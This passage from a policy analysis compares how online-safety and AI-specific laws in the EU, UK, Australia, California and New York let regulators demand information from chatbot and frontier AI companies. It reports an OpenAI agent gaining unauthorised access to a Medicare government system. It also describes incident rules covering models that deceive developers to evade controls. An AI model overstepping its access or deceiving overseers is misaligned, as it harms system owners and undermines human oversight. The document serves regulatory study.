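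Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department and probably isn't an authority with which eSafety can freely share information, so consent would be the safest basis for sharing there too. The Commission can show material to experts it appoints, who are bound by the same secrecy rules. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so sharing material with it may not count as disclosure, but under EU law officials are generally expected to use information for the purpose for which they collected it.

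An outside researcher could work for a regulator on similar terms, but would have to keep the material confidential. Independent researchers can instead seek data from the companies. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from designated services, and since 2025 British ministers have had the power to create a similar scheme. The Australian draft provides for one too, but only for researchers who are employed by an Australian university and whose project has ethics approval. These schemes do not cover a company's confidential answers to the regulator, so an academic who measured how often Grok's filters failed would have no right to see any figure X had given Ofcom for comparison.

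## Would information powers written for AI do the job better?

Information powers written for AI would probably do the job better for the most advanced models. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's safety documents and examine the model, even if no designated service uses it. But AI-specific laws mostly apply to companies that train very large models, which leaves out most companion apps. No regulator appears to have publicly used the strongest of these powers. Australia is widening its online-safety law to cover more of what chatbots do, and plans a separate AI safety regulator.

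### Using the powers that already exist

Online-safety regulators can already demand information. Their staff know how to write the demands, and courts in Australia and Britain have rejected several of the arguments companies use to delay. A new AI regulator might have to spend years fighting similar cases over the wording of its own law.

Online-safety information powers also apply to small companies. Nomi has seven staff and builds on models that other developers trained, so a law for frontier developers (those that train the most advanced models) would not normally cover it. Yet Nomi and the other companion apps gave the most revealing answers any of the three regulators has published. Many of the failures at those companies, such as the weak age checks, had little to do with how advanced their models were.

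The main argument against relying on online-safety law is that its duties are too narrow. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026. eSafety would have struggled to ask OpenAI about this in a reporting notice, because the Expectations are about keeping people safe when they use online services, not about what an AI agent does to a government computer system.

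The categories also waste time. The Commission took ten months to decide that ChatGPT was a search engine, whereas an AI law can apply to the model directly. Such laws also have boundaries, usually based on computing power or revenue, but numerical thresholds give companies less to dispute.

Lack of expertise is a weaker objection than limited duties. A machine-learning specialist would probably have asked the companion apps for their classifiers' recall instead of error rates, but a regulator can hire or borrow specialists. It needs a legislature to widen its duties.

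### What the AI laws add

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a model's provider to hand over the model's technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. The documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach before it asks.

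The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which means something different in the Digital Services Act. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the provider's information was insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission could therefore run its own experiments, which it may not be able to do under the Digital Services Act.

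California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose specified information at specified times, rather than setting up a regulator that can send them questionnaires. The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and has extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which online-safety powers do not cover.

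SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Loss of control over a model also counts, but only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach might not have qualified. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline.

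| Law | Who must provide information | Trigger | What the authorities can get | Maximum penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Anyone who appears to hold it | A need linked to Ofcom's online safety functions | Any information, probably including new tests | £18 million or 10% of revenue |
| EU Digital Services Act | Designated services, and others who may know about a breach | A suspected breach, or monitoring of compliance | Documents, data and explanations of algorithms | Usually 1% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
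| Australia's September draft | Providers for reports, any person for documents | Better transparency or practices for reports, relevance to compliance for documents | Answers, documents and sworn evidence | About A$10.9 million for reports, A$1.8 million for documents |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Assessing compliance or investigating systemic risk | Test results, documentation and model access | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
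| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A new model, an incident or a regular deadline | Safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Similar to California | Safety frameworks and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. SB 53 and RAISE have the advantage of requiring developers to report some problems before anyone asks.

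There is little evidence yet of how any of these laws works in practice. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have announced a formal demand or evaluation under Articles 91 and 92.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and large developers have published frameworks under it. In February the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and no penalty seems to have followed. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027.

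### Australia's Digital Duty of Care

Australia has chosen to extend its online-safety law first. The House of Representatives passed the Digital Duty of Care bill in October with 23 amendments, and the government then made a deal with the Greens to get it through the Senate (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). ABC News reports that the Senate approved the bill by 36 votes to 23 and that it completed its passage on 25 November. It takes effect in about a year. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

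The Parliament of Australia's September draft keeps the old service categories but puts nearly all of them under a single duty to provide a safe online environment, as far as reasonably practicable. Under this draft, which may differ from the final law, it would matter much less whether Grok was part of a social media service or a designated internet service. Exceptions include some rules that apply only to social media and cover features such as endless feeds.

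The draft also adds a category for online services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another service. Most chatbots already count as designated internet services, so the new category may matter mainly for unusual products, such as an image generator that runs on a user's own phone.

The definition of harm may be a more important change. Under the draft, material or conduct can cause harm "whether or not engaged in or experienced by a user". This covers what a chatbot generates and harm to a woman whose photograph somebody else turns into a fake nude, although neither the chatbot nor the woman is a user. The draft exempts lawful private communications only when they are "solely between consenting adults", so conversations with a chatbot presumably do not qualify.

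One of the House's amendments, written for chatbots, expands the harms that services must address to include AI that simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence "in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which quotes The Guardian. Children can still use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment gives eSafety a clear reason to ask a companion app how long children spend talking to it, and whether the company has trained its characters to discourage them from leaving.

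The draft would make several practical changes to eSafety's information powers:

- eSafety could make a foreign provider name a contact person who lives in Australia. Giving a notice to that person would count as giving it to the provider.
- Anyone who refused to produce documents or answer questions in an investigation could face up to 12 months in prison, as well as a civil penalty.
- eSafety staff could generate material with AI when they tested a service under an invented identity, unless producing that material was a crime.
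- eSafety would have to consider the burden on the provider before requiring a transparency report, and give reasons. The provider could ask a tribunal to review the decision.

The Greens also obtained a right for Australians to sue platforms that breach the duty. These lawsuits could produce information that no regulator has asked for, because plaintiffs can usually ask the court to order the other side to disclose relevant documents.

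Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap told a Senate inquiry that the law could cause widespread censorship because platforms would remove too much content to avoid liability. A senior Google executive added that the age-check rule could force the company to block under-18s from Gmail. The eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, replied that she had seen no sign of over-censoring in the past two years (Stan, 2026, *Australia’s online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*). She blamed most excessive removals on automated moderation without human checks, but accepted that a narrower definition of harmful content could help her office enforce the law.

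The companies have a reasonable point about vague definitions, because a platform facing a fine of up to 5% of its global revenue has good reason to delete borderline posts. Like the American complaints about censorship, this objection is weaker against the information powers.

The duty is also too narrow for some purposes. In a commentary on the draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argues that the duty would be unlikely to cover risks to democracy, elections or media freedom, which are central to the Digital Services Act. eSafety would therefore find it hard to ask about chatbots that give voters false information, which the Commission asked about in 2024. The draft covers the Medicare breach no better than the current law does, because nobody in Australia came across harmful material or conduct while using a service.

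### Australia's proposed AI safety regulator

On 10 November, two weeks before the duty of care passed, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator in response to the Medicare breach. Its standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026). White reports that developers would have to assess risks, report incidents, disclose their safety frameworks and allow third parties to evaluate their models. The regulator could impose penalties, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026).

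The plan combines incident reports, as in the American laws, with model evaluations, as in the EU's. It may go further than either on misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reports that a rapid review made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report such behaviour. If that duty extended to incidents that hurt nobody, it would cover cases like the Medicare breach, which SB 53 probably does not cover.

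This is still a proposal. The government had not set a date for introducing legislation when it announced the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). eSafety will therefore probably be the only one of the two able to demand information for some time.

### Two laws for one chatbot

In the EU, both kinds of law already apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI is subject to the AI Act as the developer of the models, and to the Digital Services Act as the provider of a designated search engine.

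The simplest way to divide the work is to use the AI Act for questions about a model and the Digital Services Act for questions about the service. The AI Office would ask whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the officials who supervise platforms would ask about age checks and user complaints. In the case of Grok, if X said that only xAI had the test results, the Commission could ask xAI for them under the AI Act without having to suspect X of a breach, provided that the Act covered the model.

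Some problems are harder to divide this way. Suppose OpenAI updates a model and it starts agreeing with everything users say, including when they describe delusions. The problem originates in training, but the harm occurs in conversations on ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment under the Digital Services Act should also cover how the model is designed and used, starting with its training data. On that view, OpenAI might have to describe the same tests in two sets of documents.

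Recital 118 of the AI Act tries to limit this duplication. If a model is embedded in a designated platform or search engine, the Digital Services Act's risk rules apply, and the model is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties unless significant risks emerge that those rules do not cover. This could save OpenAI some paperwork but also create a gap, because OpenAI might tell the AI Office that it had dealt with a risk in its assessment of ChatGPT, then argue that the designation covered only search. The presumption also makes little sense when OpenAI sells other companies access to the same model, because their products are not part of ChatGPT. Recitals guide how courts read a law but do not create binding rules, so the AI Office could reasonably reject such an answer.

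It helps that the Commission enforces both laws against OpenAI. Officials may not be free to use a document obtained under one law as evidence under the other. But in *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could open a new inquiry into matters it had found by chance in an earlier one. By the same reasoning, an official who saw an alarming test result in a ChatGPT risk assessment could presumably prompt a new request under the AI Act.

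The Commission might be able to fine a company under both laws for the same conduct. In *bpost* (2022), the Court allowed two authorities to punish a company over the same facts if the laws had different aims, the authorities coordinated closely and the total penalty was proportionate.

Australia would find coordination harder, because eSafety and the AI regulator would presumably be separate bodies. Parliament could let them share companies' answers and accept a single risk assessment. Without such rules, OpenAI might have to explain the same safety test twice. A companion app that licenses another company's model could also refer eSafety to that company for answers that only the AI regulator was equipped to judge.
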